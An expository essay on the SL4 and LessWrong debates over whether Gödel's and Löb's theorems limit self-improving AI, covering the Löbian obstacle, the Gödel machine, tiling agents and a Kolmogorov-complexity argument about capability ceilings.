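# The SL4 and LessWrong debates on whether Gödel's and Löb's theorems limit self-improving AI

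## What Gödel's and Löb's theorems say, and Yudkowsky's cartoon proof

Gödel's incompleteness theorems, from 1931, and Löb's theorem, from 1955, are results in mathematical logic about what a system of axioms can prove, especially about itself. Since the early 2000s, a small group of people interested in advanced AI has argued over whether these results limit an AI that rewrites its own code. Some thought the theorems limited how capable such a program could become. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, thought the program would instead struggle to prove that its own reasoning, or that of its next version, was trustworthy.

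The debate began on SL4, a 2000s mailing list about advanced AI and the singularity, where Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the programmer Wei Dai posted. It continued on Overcoming Bias, a blog that published Yudkowsky's essays in 2008, and then on LessWrong, the forum where those essays moved. Much of the disagreement comes from loose readings of the theorems, and the mathematics is short enough to go through carefully.

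### Formal systems, Peano Arithmetic and the box

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, set up so that a machine can check any proof. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users* explains that whether something counts as an axiom or a legal inference depends only on the shape of the symbols, not on their meaning. A typical rule is modus ponens, which lets us infer B from A and "A implies B". Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal system for statements about whole numbers.

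PA is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is *sound* if it proves only true statements. Soundness is the stronger property, since a consistent system can still prove false statements.

Gödel found a way to turn questions about PA into questions inside PA by giving every formula and every proof a code number. A computer can then calculate whether the number n codes a proof of the formula numbered m, and PA can express that calculation. So "some number codes a proof of C" is an ordinary statement of arithmetic, though an enormous one, which logicians abbreviate as □C. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* warns that this notation is a little misleading, because □C contains only the code number of C, not C itself.

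"PA proves C" is a statement about PA, made from outside it, while □C is a sentence in PA's own language, which PA may or may not prove. Most mistakes people make with Löb's theorem come from confusing the two.

### Gödel's two theorems

The first incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent formal system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic (much less than PA) and whose axioms a computer can recognise. Every such system has a sentence that it can neither prove nor refute. Gödel's example is a sentence G for which the system proves "G if and only if not □G". If the system proved G, it could also verify that proof and so prove □G, which would contradict G. A consistent system therefore never proves G, so G is true. To show that the system cannot refute G either, Gödel needed a slightly stronger condition called ω-consistency, which means that the system never proves that some number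 has a property while also refuting the property for 0, 1, 2 and so on. J. Barkley Rosser later proved the theorem assuming only consistency, using a different sentence.

The second theorem is that a system cannot prove its own consistency if it meets the earlier conditions and can also prove a few basic facts about its own provability. PA is strong enough to do this, and so is ZFC, the set theory in which mathematicians can formalise most of their subject. For PA, the unprovable sentence is "not □⊥", where ⊥ is some fixed absurdity such as "0 is not equal to 0". This is how "PA is consistent" is written in arithmetic.

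The theorem is limited to consistent systems because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. *The Unprovability of Consistency* points out that even if PA could prove itself consistent, the proof would give nobody a reason to believe it. The theorem mainly restricts how one system can prove another consistent. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, but no system weaker than ZFC can prove that ZFC is. Someone who trusts ZFC can add "ZFC is consistent" as a new axiom, but the theorem then applies to the enlarged system, and to every further system extended in the same way.

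The second theorem also gives the standard example of a system that is consistent but unsound, which came up in the comments on a LessWrong post, *Löb's theorem simply shows that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness*. The system is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". It is unsound because that axiom is false, but it is consistent because a contradiction in it would amount to a PA proof of PA's consistency, and no such proof exists.

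### Löb's theorem and the Cartoon Guide

Gödel's G is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence H equivalent to its own *provability*. Does PA prove it? Martin Löb answered three years later with a more general result:

**If PA proves "□C implies C", then PA proves C.**

Henkin's H satisfies "□H implies H" by construction, so by Löb's theorem PA proves H. If PA is sound, "□C implies C" is true for every C, but PA can prove this implication only when it can also prove C, as the philosopher Graham Priest stresses in *Inference* (2021).

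Most people in the AI debate met the theorem through *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, which Yudkowsky posted on Overcoming Bias on 17 August 2008. He and Marcello Herreshoff had doodled the theorem because they wanted to see its truth "at a glance". Yudkowsky thanks Herreshoff and the logician Torkel Franzén in the cartoon. It shows PA as a friendly character whose statements have all turned out true so far. That record is only inductive evidence, and induction sometimes fails, so it would be nicer if PA could prove its own soundness.

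Gödel had already ruled this out in general, so the cartoon covers special cases. For example, we would like PA to prove "if PA proves 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5". Since 1 + 2 is not 5, that would show that PA never proves 1 + 2 = 5. But by Löb's theorem, if PA proved this conditional, it would also prove 1 + 2 = 5. The same applies to harder statements. If PA proved "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is correct", it would also prove the conjecture.

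The proof depends on a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then C". PA has no phrase like "this sentence", so L has to contain a recipe for producing a copy of L, including the recipe itself. Programs that print their own source code work the same way. PA can then prove "L if and only if (□L implies C)". At this stage, L has been constructed but not proved.

Three facts about provability do the rest of the work:

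- **A1.** If PA proves X, then PA proves □X. A proof is a finite object with a code number, and PA can check it.
- **A2.** PA proves "□X implies □□X". This is A1 carried out inside PA, and it is the laborious one: the textbook chapter puts it at about a dozen pages of tedious work.
- **A3.** PA proves "□(X implies Y) implies (□X implies □Y)". Put a proof of X after a proof of "X implies Y", add one line, and the result is a proof of Y.

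The cartoon's derivation has ten steps. PA proves every line below, where → means "implies" and ↔ means "if and only if".

1. □L ↔ □(□L → C). This follows from the way L is built.
2. □C → C. This is Löb's hypothesis, the thing we suppose PA can prove.
3. □(□L → C) → (□□L → □C), by A3.
4. □L → (□□L → □C), from 1 and 3.
5. □L → □□L, by A2.
6. □L → □C, from 4 and 5.
7. □L → C, from 6 and 2.
8. □(□L → C), from 7 by A1.
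9. □L, from 8 and 1.
10. C, from 9 and 7.

The proof uses the hypothesis only once, at step 7. Everything up to step 6 holds for any C. The cartoon's label for step 9 mistakenly leaves out step 8, as a reader pointed out in the comments.

The cartoon compares L with a sentence that really is paradoxical: "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then what it says holds, and its "if" part is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. That is what the sentence says, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. Logicians call this Curry's paradox, after Haskell Curry, who published a version in 1942.

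The Santa Claus argument has the same structure as Löb's, as Priest shows by setting the two side by side. But it uses truth where Löb's uses provability, and it assumes that "S is true" and S imply each other for every sentence S. Löb's argument has to take the step from □C to C as a hypothesis, so it shows only that if PA proves "□C → C", then PA proves C. PA also has no formula that means "true" for all its own sentences, so it cannot express the Santa Claus sentence.

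Priest is not entirely happy with this standard account. To prove something is to establish it, so every instance of "□C → C" looks true by the meaning of "prove", and we might expect a good axiom system to prove them all. Some systems of arithmetic do, using a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. This is a real way out, but these systems contain contradictions and give up modus ponens, and few people designing a reasoning system would want to accept that.

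Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when C is ⊥. The sentence "□⊥ → ⊥" is logically equivalent to "not □⊥", the statement that PA is consistent. So if PA proves its own consistency, it proves ⊥ and is inconsistent. Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's. Suppose PA proves "□C → C". Then PA with "not C" as an extra axiom proves "not □C", the statement that PA has no proof of C. This is equivalent to the consistency of the enlarged system, because adding "not C" to PA produces a contradiction exactly when PA proves C. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, and PA proves C.

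### The puzzle that proves 2 = 1

The post closes with a puzzle. The deduction theorem is a standard result of logic: if adding a hypothesis H to a system lets you prove F, then the system on its own proves "H → F". Löb's theorem, in Yudkowsky's deliberately casual paraphrase, shows that whenever we have "□C → C", we can prove C. Put the two together and we seem to get, for every C,

(□C → C) → C.

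"(X → Y) → Y" implies "not X → Y", because when X is false, "X → Y" holds automatically, and Y follows. Substituting □C for X and C for Y gives "not □C → C", which means that every statement without a proof is true. Yudkowsky concludes that because he cannot prove that 2 = 1, "2 = 1" is true. The puzzle is to find the flaw in this argument.

Larry D'Anna, one of the commenters who solved the puzzle, rejected the answer that the argument fails because nobody has shown 2 = 1 to be unprovable, which would amount to proving PA consistent. The argument gives 2 = 1 whether or not 2 = 1 has a proof, so the error must come earlier.

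D'Anna first answered that the deduction theorem does not apply. That theorem needs a proof of C from PA *with "□C → C" added as an assumption*, while Löb's theorem assumes that PA by itself proves "□C → C". Yudkowsky wanted more, and hinted that an exact answer had to name one of the ten steps. Why can't we add "□C → C" to PA, run the ten steps again in the enlarged system, and arrive at C?

The error is in step 8, as Douglas Knight and then D'Anna worked out. The first seven steps are valid, and the enlarged system proves "□L → C", using the added assumption at step 7. Step 8 then needs □(□L → C). But □ still means "provable in PA", and we have no proof of "□L → C" in PA without the assumption. A1 covers only what PA itself proves. Step 8 would need a further principle, which IssaRice states in *Eliezer Yudkowsky's Löb's theorem puzzle*: if the enlarged system proves a statement, it also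 proves that the statement is provable in PA. A1 doesn't guarantee this, since assuming "□C → C" doesn't put a proof of it into PA.

The case where C is "2 = 1" shows that some step in the argument must fail. The added assumption, "if PA proves 2 = 1, then 2 = 1", is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent. If PA is sound, this assumption is true, and adding a true axiom to a sound system cannot yield 2 = 1.

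Letting □ mean provability in the enlarged system would only move the failure from step 8 to step 7, because the added assumption is about PA and would no longer fit the new □. Another commenter, Sebastian Hagen, asked whether that was the intended reading, and D'Anna replied that □ refers to PA throughout.

PA does prove "□(□C → C) → □C", which is Löb's theorem written inside PA. For C = "2 = 1" this becomes "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 2 = 1", which is Gödel's second theorem again and is harmless. D'Anna thought the misused deduction theorem and the failing step were both correct diagnoses. Brian Jaress, also in the comments, complained that it was odd to locate an error by pointing to a step in somebody else's valid proof. That seems fair, though step 8 is where confusing PA with PA plus an assumption makes the argument go wrong.

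### What the post claims about AI, and about soundness

The post is often cited in arguments about AI, but it discusses AI only in one parenthesis, where Yudkowsky writes that an inability to trust the assertions of a proof system isomorphic to one's own "may be an issue for self-modifying AIs". The post sets no limit on what such an AI could do, and it gives no argument for extending the result from PA to a working program. A follow-up two days later, *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*, drew on the theorem by analogy. In the comments to the original post, one reader connected it with Yudkowsky's earlier SL4 messages on the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite useful.

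Just before the parenthesis, Yudkowsky makes a bolder claim, taking the theorem to mean that no mathematical system can "assert its own soundness" and stay consistent. In March 2023 Thoth Hermes asked on LessWrong where this claim came from, in *Why do the Sequences say that "Löb's Theorem shows…"* ("the Sequences" are Yudkowsky's collected essays from that period). Hermes objected that the theorem does not directly state this, and that the claim seemed to rest on PA's being unable to prove negations such as "1 + 3 is not 5".

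The worry about negations is a misreading. PA proves "1 + 2 is not 5", but it cannot prove that it has no proof of "1 + 2 = 5". The bold sentence does follow from the theorem. If a system at least as strong as PA proves "□C → C" for every C, it proves this even for a C it already refutes, such as "2 + 2 = 5". By Löb's theorem it then proves that C as well, so it is inconsistent.

Hermes was right that the wording is compressed, all the same. PA cannot even state its own soundness as a single sentence, because that would take a formula meaning "true", as a commenter on the earlier LessWrong post about soundness explained. It can only state soundness one case at a time, as the endless list of sentences "□C → C". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were more careful in a later formulation, which *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* quotes: no formal system at least as powerful as PA can "prove its own soundness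 schema". A schema is exactly such a list. (The later wording still needs the word "consistent", since an inconsistent system proves every sentence on the list.)

The problem arises when a system asserts its own consistency. PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" is a good system. But suppose we build a system T from PA plus the axiom "T is consistent", using the same recipe trick that produced L. The new axiom is about T itself, so all ten steps work with □ read as "provable in T", and T proves 2 = 1. Asserting consistency, which is weaker than asserting soundness, is enough to make T inconsistent.

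Löb's theorem is also less restrictive than "PA cannot trust its own proofs" suggests. D'Anna noted in the 2008 thread that ZF, a standard set theory, proves that everything PA proves is true of the whole numbers. Another reader of the Cartoon Guide suggested replacing "some proof of C exists" with "this particular object is a proof of C". For any specific number n, PA does prove "if n codes a proof of C, then C". If n codes such a proof, PA proves C, and if it doesn't, PA proves that it doesn't, which makes the conditional trivially true. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent the use in PA of any proof that has been written down, and the restriction applies only to proofs that nobody has yet produced.

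## Can a self-rewriting prover approve its successor?

A program that replaces its own proof-checker must decide whether to adopt the new checker before that checker has accepted anything, so it has to rely on proofs that nobody has yet produced. Yudkowsky raised this problem on SL4 in October 2004, in the thread "A difficulty with AI reflectivity". The example was the Gödel machine, which the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a year earlier.

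### How the Gödel machine works

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that runs on a known computer for a single "life" of numbered time steps. It receives inputs, some of which count as rewards, and its goal is to maximise a utility function, typically the expected sum of all rewards from now until the last step. Time spent thinking therefore leaves less time to collect rewards.

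Its initial code has two parts. One is a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for a provably good reason to replace the code, including the proof searcher itself.

The searcher starts from axioms about how each instruction changes the computer's memory, which events bring positive or negative rewards, and whatever the designers know about the environment. It also has the standard axioms of arithmetic and probability, the utility function, and a full description of the machine's initial code. The machine can contain this description of itself without circularity, just as a program can print its own source.

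The machine searches for proofs by running many small programs that Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. They can change the current proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as "append this axiom" or "apply this rule to these two theorems", so they can't add an invalid step. The machine gives each technique w time in proportion to its prior probability P(w). In phase i, every technique with P(w) of at least 2^−i runs for 2^i × P(w) steps. If technique w would produce a proof in f steps, the search finds that proof in time proportional to f/P(w).

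Besides building a proof, a technique can write a candidate replacement program. The machine switches to the candidate only when it has proved a *target theorem*, which has the form

utility(switch at time t) > utility(do not switch at time t).

"Do not switch" means continuing the search, so its utility already includes the value of any better replacement the search would find later. Schmidhuber concludes that every switch the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that switching now beats waiting for another candidate. His theorem assumes the axioms are consistent, but strictly it requires them to be sound, because a target theorem proved from consistent axioms could still be false.

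Some target theorems should be easy to prove. If the best strategy is to press a lever forever, a short proof may show that the machine should stop preparing and start pressing. Schmidhuber also thinks it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a proof-search subroutine is worth the few steps the change takes, whatever the exact utilities are. He accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove.

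### Yudkowsky's difficulty

Michael Roy Ames, replying on 19 October, quoted a line from Yudkowsky's opening message about Löb's theorem and languages that contain their own truth predicate. Ben Goertzel's reply includes Yudkowsky's main premise, that the Gödel machine must prove that "if the proof-verifier accepts P, then P" to switch to a new theorem-prover or proof-verifier.

The premise is plausible because the new program will act on whatever its verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts a false target theorem, the new program may rewrite itself into something useless or harmful. The old program can't check the new one's proofs in advance, so it seems to need a guarantee covering every P.

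Löb's theorem rules out this guarantee when the new verifier uses the same axioms as the old one. The guarantee is then "□P → P" (if P is provable, P is true) for every P, and a system that proves all of these proves everything. This leaves only weaker verifiers, because a stronger one accepts everything the old one accepts, and a guarantee for it would include a guarantee for the old one.

In a passage that Paul Fidika quoted in the thread, Yudkowsky considered giving the machine an extra assumption. Theory-0 is the original set of axioms, and Theory-1 adds the assumption that Theory-0 is consistent. A prover using Theory-1 can write a successor and prove it consistent, but the successor has to use Theory-0. The successor can't prove Theory-0 consistent, so it can't approve another prover of its own strength, and the machine gets only one rewrite. Adding more assumptions of the same kind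 allows more rewrites, but each rewrite uses up one assumption.

This passage requires only consistency, whereas the original premise required soundness. Consistency guarantees the truth of theorems claiming that every number passes some mechanical test, as Goldbach's conjecture does. If such a claim were false, the system could refute it by checking a counterexample, so a consistent system couldn't also prove it. For more complicated statements, the machine would need to assume soundness, but under either assumption it eventually runs out of rewrites.

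### Equivalence, and the electric shocks

Goertzel suspected that Yudkowsky was asking the machine to do more than it needed to. He suggested the weaker condition that if the new verifier accepts P, then either P is true or the old verifier would have accepted P.

Wei Dai had a neater version. He said the purpose of a new prover is to prove theorems faster, so the machine doesn't need it to prove theorems the old one couldn't. The machine only has to show that the new prover proves a statement if and only if the old one does.

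Wei Dai's condition avoids Löb's theorem. Here □₁P means "the old prover can prove P" and □₂P means "the new prover can prove P". Yudkowsky's condition, □₂P → P, requires that whatever the new prover can prove is true. Wei Dai's, □₂P ↔ □₁P, requires only that the two provers can prove the same statements. When the provers are identical, Yudkowsky's condition becomes the forbidden □₁P → P, while Wei Dai's becomes □₁P ↔ □₁P, which is trivially true. When they differ, the machine might prove the equivalence by finding a routine that converts each kind of proof into the other, without having to determine whether any of the theorems are true.

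Yudkowsky answered on 21 October that Schmidhuber's machine searches for higher expected utility rather than equivalence, and that a program that does the same thing faster may just be "generating dreadfully wrong answers even faster". He imagined a machine whose problem solver keeps pressing a button that delivers an electric shock. Doubling the solver's speed would double the number of shocks. To count a speed-up as an improvement, the machine has to establish that the program it is speeding up works.

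For a prover, this brings back the original difficulty. A faster proof search is valuable if it leads to good rewrites, and the machine makes a rewrite when it has *proved* that the rewrite is good. To infer "it will be good" from "I will have proved it", the machine again needs □P → P. Schmidhuber's confidence about doubling the speed of a subroutine seems to rely on this step.

Yudkowsky's example shows that Wei Dai's condition covers only part of what the machine has to prove, not that the condition is wrong. Equivalence guarantees that the new prover is at least as reliable as the old one, but a machine that maximises utility also needs a reason to value the old one.

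### A two-part repair, and the search for axioms

In the same message Yudkowsky proposed fixing this by splitting the machine in two and judging each part by a different test. For everything except the verifier, the machine would look for proofs of higher expected utility, assuming that the verifier accepts only correct theorems. He wasn't sure it could safely assume this. For the verifier, it would ignore utility and prove only that the new verifier accepts nothing the old one would reject.

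Some parts of the machine, such as the interface between the verifier and everything else, would then have to stay fixed, so the machine would no longer be fully self-modifying, as Schmidhuber had claimed it was. The old system would also have to contain a description of itself together with the rule for replacing verifiers, so that the new system could inherit the rule. Yudkowsky knew of no existing mathematics for this and warned that the idea might contain "some catastrophic flaw".

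One weakness of the verifier's test is that it runs in only one direction, so a new verifier that accepts nothing would pass. Wei Dai's two-way condition excludes that case. In the passage Fidika quoted, Yudkowsky himself said it was unclear how the machine would judge a new verifier to be *better*, even after proving it admissible.

He didn't want this solution for a seed AI anyway, because he wanted an AI that could weigh the merits of classical and intuitionistic mathematics. Intuitionists reject the general rule that every statement is either true or false. Under his repair, a machine that began with classical arithmetic could move to the intuitionistic version, whose theorems are a subset of the classical ones, but it could never move back.

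Wei Dai thought the split was unnecessary because the designers could get the same result by choosing the initial axioms carefully. Under those axioms, the machine could prove that a new verifier raises expected utility only by proving that the verifier accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one, but faster. He admitted that such a machine would miss many improvements and couldn't fix a mistake in its axioms, such as a careless utility function.

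Yudkowsky replied the next day, "How do you do this?" He could imagine proving that a shortcut always gives the right answer, as one can prove that alpha-beta search, a standard method in chess programs, picks the same move as a full search of the game tree. Proving that a shortcut *probably* helps seemed to him a new kind of problem, and proving it about a theorem-prover that rewrites other programs seemed harder still. He knew of no formal system for expected utility that could do this, and he wanted to know "which axioms will do the trick".

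Wei Dai's idea works in a narrow sense, because designers could add an axiom that a faster, equivalent verifier is worth having. Such an axiom doesn't imply □P → P, so Löb's theorem doesn't rule it out. But the machine would be assuming its own verifier is valuable without proving it, and the axiom would cover only successors that prove the same theorems. Yudkowsky wanted a general reason for an AI to trust its reasoning, so this wouldn't have satisfied him.

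### The argument resumes on LessWrong

The dispute resumed about seven years later under a LessWrong post, *AI reflection problem*. Yudkowsky had made the topic a large part of a talk at the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. The post's author had tried several times to write up a solution, found that each attempt was badly wrong, and settled for summarising the problem. One commenter brought up Wei Dai's 2004 reply, which looked correct to them.

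Another commenter objected that the machine could copy its theorem prover in this way, but not the decision rule that allows the copying. Suppose the machine does whatever PA proves to be good on the assumption that PA is consistent. In effect, it acts on proofs in a larger system, PA plus "PA is consistent". Building a successor with the same rule raises the original problem again for this larger system, because the machine would have to show that whatever the larger system proves to be good really is good. The assumption that PA is consistent isn't enough to show this, because it doesn't imply that the larger system is consistent. If it did, the larger system would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

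This commenter also noticed that the Gödel machine avoids some of the difficulty because it compares a new design directly with its current one. As an odd consequence, the machine might be willing to rewrite itself into a certain program but unwilling to build the same program any other way and hand over control to it.

Someone else asked why consistency should matter to a machine that only compares expected utilities. The answer was that the Gödel machine takes expectations over states of its environment and can't assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Without a proof that the successor is consistent, or some probability that it is, the machine can't calculate the successor's expected utility.

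A commenter also doubted that Löb's theorem was the main obstacle. A switch has to beat every alternative the search might find later, so the machine's first switch is likely to be straight to the best strategy. In Schmidhuber's lever example, the machine would never upgrade its prover, because it would start pressing the lever. In harder cases, where the best strategy is uncomputable or the axioms are too weak to prove that it is best, it wasn't clear that the machine would ever switch.

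The same discussion produced a design in which the prover never changes. A fixed program, M, holds the utility function and searches for proofs, while a second program, O, acts in the world. O initially does nothing. When M proves that another program would do better than O, it replaces O with that program. A fully self-modifying machine might need a century to find its first rewrite, but M could use the same century to find an O that improves itself, so keeping M fixed seems to lose little.

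This is a good answer to the claim that Löb's theorem rules out self-improvement altogether, because M can replace O many times without approving a new version of M. The difficulty returns if O is a prover that approves its own successors. M may be able to approve O by using stronger axioms, but O still can't approve equally strong successors. The proposal's author also pointed out that M treats programs as if they existed outside the physical world, so M might install an O that accidentally digs up the hardware M runs on. Another reader replied that fixing this flaw would force M to reason about being modified by O, and so about itself.

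### AI(7) and its descendants

Benja Fallenstein turned the problem into a game on LessWrong. You start with one point. In each round your opponent, Professor Quirrell from the Harry Potter books, shows you a program, and you can take your winnings, double your score or self-destruct. If you double, you accept the program, and it makes the choice in the next round, when Quirrell shows it another program. Quirrell wants you to self-destruct. You should therefore accept only programs that never self-destruct and that accept only programs that are safe in the same way.

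Fallenstein built a sequence of formal systems to play it. PA(0) is ordinary PA. PA(1) adds the assumption that whatever PA(0) proves is true, PA(2) adds the same assumption about PA(1), and so on. These assumptions have to cover statements about an arbitrary number or program, so the list of sentences "□C → C" is not quite enough. The player AI(n) doubles if it finds a PA(n) proof that the program in front of it is safe, and otherwise takes its winnings.

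Suppose AI(7) is playing and Quirrell shows it AI(6). PA(7) proves that AI(6) accepts only programs that PA(6) proves safe. PA(7) also assumes that PA(6)'s theorems are true, so it concludes that these programs are safe, and AI(7) doubles. If Quirrell shows AI(7) a copy of AI(7), the argument fails, because PA(7) does not assume that its own theorems are true.

Quirrell can do best for this family of players by offering AI(6), AI(5) and so on down to AI(0), which makes seven doublings and a score of 128. AI(0) can then accept only programs that plain PA proves safe, such as one that always takes its winnings. It can't use this reasoning to accept another AI(0), even though AI(0) is safe.

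There is a cheap way out, which is to write a program that recognises exact copies of itself and accepts them. It can go on doubling for as long as Quirrell keeps offering the same program, but it doesn't help an AI that wants to change. Fallenstein's own solution was to replace the fixed number n with a symbol K that could stand for any whole number. A reader found a flaw in the first proof, and Fallenstein posted a new one. Call a program "safe for K steps" if no chain of K or fewer acceptances starting from it ends in self-destruction. The new system, PA(K+1) with K left unspecified, assumes that PA(K)'s theorems are true, and the new player accepts a program if this system proves it safe for K steps. The argument that the player can accept itself goes like this:

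1. Suppose the player accepts a program p. Then the system proves that p is safe for K steps.
2. That proof works whatever number K stands for. If K is at least 1, we can replace K with K − 1 throughout, which gives a proof in PA(K) that p is safe for K − 1 steps.
3. The system assumes that PA(K)'s theorems are true, so p is safe for K − 1 steps.
4. A player that never self-destructs, and accepts only programs that are safe for K − 1 steps, is itself safe for K steps.

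The system can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that the player is safe for K steps, and the player accepts its own copy. It also accepts close variants, such as a copy that searches longer for proofs. Each approval still uses up a step, but the successor starts again from K because K doesn't stand for a particular number. Fallenstein wondered whether this was just a hack and whether it would extend from a game with safe and unsafe moves to an agent that maximises expected utility.

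### What "Tiling Agents" solved

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff released a draft on the problem, and Yudkowsky announced it on LessWrong in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano had helped refine the work at a workshop in November 2012. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very like itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern can repeat indefinitely. In the most straightforward formal version, the agent can't approve a successor that uses the same mathematics. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*.

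The draft showed that technical methods can avoid the obstacle, first for agents that reason in formal logic and then for agents in deterministic environments they only partly know. So Löb's theorem blocks the obvious way of trusting an equal successor, but not every way.

The draft had only what its abstract called a "very crude extension" of its methods to probabilities and expected utility. The methods for logical proof didn't carry over because new evidence can lower a probability, whereas new information never undoes a proof. The draft also left unsolved the case of agents with limited computing power, which can't search for the best possible successor. Accepting any successor that is good enough seemed too weak a rule, and Yudkowsky thought that Schmidhuber's rule of swapping whenever the new program provably beats the old one was underspecified.

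Yudkowsky argued for using proofs because the risks of successive rewrites add up. If each rewrite carries an independent 1% chance of disaster, an AI has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 rewrites. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, so if the axioms are true, the hundredth rewrite is as safe as the first. He granted that the draft was very far from how a realistic AI would work and compared it to describing a perfect chess player with infinite computing power. Such a description isn't enough to build a chess computer, but someone who can't give one is probably confused about chess.

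Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, extended this work slightly. Their agent, like a Gödel machine, approves a change to itself only after proving that the change is safe. Under certain assumptions about the outside world, it can justify changes that leave most of its design intact, and they expected most changes to be of this kind.

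Some readers of the 2013 draft questioned why anyone should study self-improvement through proofs. One commenter imagined a chess program that tracks which ways of scoring a position tend to win games and adjusts its scoring to match. It improves itself without proving anything about its next version, so the Löbian obstacle never comes up. Yudkowsky replied that the draft was meant as a starting point, precise enough for people to say exactly what it couldn't do. When another commenter objected that an AI might not need to modify itself so deeply, the reply was that "nobody said you needed to solve the Lob problem to build an AGI" (an AI with general, human-like abilities), only to build a *Friendly* AI, one whose goals reliably stay good for people as it rewrites itself.

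## Does incompleteness put a ceiling on intelligence?

The Löbian obstacle is about whether an AI can trust its successor. Some people on SL4 and LessWrong made a stronger claim, that incompleteness limits how *capable* an AI can become, meaning how well it performs tasks, whether or not it can prove that it will. They rarely wrote out the argument in full, but it seems to go like this:

1. An AI is a formal system.
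2. Every formal system misses some truths.
3. So an AI that keeps improving itself must eventually reach a ceiling.

### Is an AI a formal system?

A Gödel machine comes close to being a formal system, since it rewrites itself only when a theorem justifies the change. Most AI programs don't work this way. A program that recognises faces, for example, has no axioms, and its outputs are guesses, some of them wrong. Gödel's theorems cover only consistent systems, so they don't directly apply to a program that sometimes contradicts itself.

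In the 2004 thread, Goertzel argued that AI based on theorem-proving is limited because it misses every unprovable improvement, and that chance or contact with the world could push an inconsistent system into states that its axioms don't predict. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI should be able to handle a contradiction without concluding everything, but he didn't see inconsistency as a source of power. An inconsistent system may prove more, but the extra theorems are worth nothing unless the system tends to prove true and useful things.

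The ceiling argument can also be made without formal systems. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. No AI that runs on a computer can solve this "halting problem", whether or not it reasons from axioms.

Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, but real computers have finite memory. Powell (2009) made this point on SL4 in *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*. A deterministic machine with N possible states must halt or repeat a state within N + 1 steps, and once it repeats a state it will loop forever, so the halting problem is solvable in principle for such a machine. Powell thought that an AI could check its own code this way, one small piece at a time, using terabytes of storage. But Powell's estimate squared the number of bits of memory instead of raising 2 to that number. A single megabyte has about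 2^8,000,000 possible states, which is too many for this method to help an AI in practice.

So the first premise is false of most AI systems, but the premise "an AI is a program" can replace it and still imply that there are questions the AI can't answer correctly.

### Which truths does it miss?

The second premise is true of the systems that Gödel's first theorem covers, but which truths a system misses depends on the system. Cosma Shalizi's online note *Gödel's Theorem* gives the example of Goodstein's theorem, a statement about whole numbers that PA can't prove but stronger set theories can. An AI that began with PA could adopt those stronger axioms and prove it.

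The stronger system misses other truths, and so does every later one. This doesn't create a ceiling. Someone counting upwards always has numbers left to count, but no particular number stops them. However, if a fixed program chooses all the new axioms without any outside information, and they are all true, then there are arithmetical truths it will never prove, however long it runs.

Incompleteness puts a ceiling on capability only if capability depends on the truths a system can't prove, and Gödel's theorems don't show that it does. They show, for example, that a system can't prove its own consistency, but not that it needs this proof to design a faster chip or cure a disease. An AI could keep getting better at both even if there were always infinitely many truths it couldn't prove.

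Computers have been settling open problems in mathematics for decades, even though mathematics is where we would most expect incompleteness to get in the way. In 1996 William McCune's theorem-proving program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a claim about the axioms of Boolean algebra that had been open since the 1930s. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a huge computer search to show that however we split the positive whole numbers into two groups, one group will contain three numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c². Neither result contradicts Gödel, because a computer-checked proof derives its conclusion from the checker's axioms, and Gödel's theorem concerns truths that cannot be derived from them. The hard part was finding the proofs, although either problem might have seemed possibly unprovable before it was solved.

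### Fidika's impossible task

Paul Fidika gave the best version of the ceiling argument on SL4, in a message of 21 October 2004. He described a task that an AI can't do, rather than a truth that it can't prove. He warned that he barely understood the theory he was using, but his central calculation is right.

The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. The handbook chapter *Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (1990) explains that a program of about log n bits can print a string of n ones, so such a string has low complexity. A string of n bits is *incompressible* if no program shorter than n bits prints it. Incompressible strings exist for every n, because there are 2^n strings of n bits and only 2^n − 1 programs shorter than n bits.

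Fidika's task is to print the first incompressible string of length n, in the usual order of binary strings, and then halt. Exactly one string is correct. Suppose the AI prints some string X:

1. The AI's program, the description of the task and the number n together make up a program that prints X.
2. The length of this combined program is the length of the AI, plus the length of the task, plus about log n bits for writing n in binary.
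3. If n is larger than this total, a program shorter than n bits has printed X.
4. X is therefore compressible, and it is the wrong answer.

Take an AI of 8 billion bits, or one gigabyte, and a task description of 1,000 bits. Let n be 8,000,001,100, which takes 33 bits to write. The combined program has 8,000,001,033 bits, 67 fewer than n, so the AI must fail. (A careful version needs a few more bits to mark where each part ends, and a slightly larger n makes room for them.)

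Rewriting its own code doesn't help the AI. The program it started with determines every later version, so the original 8 billion bits still produce the answer.

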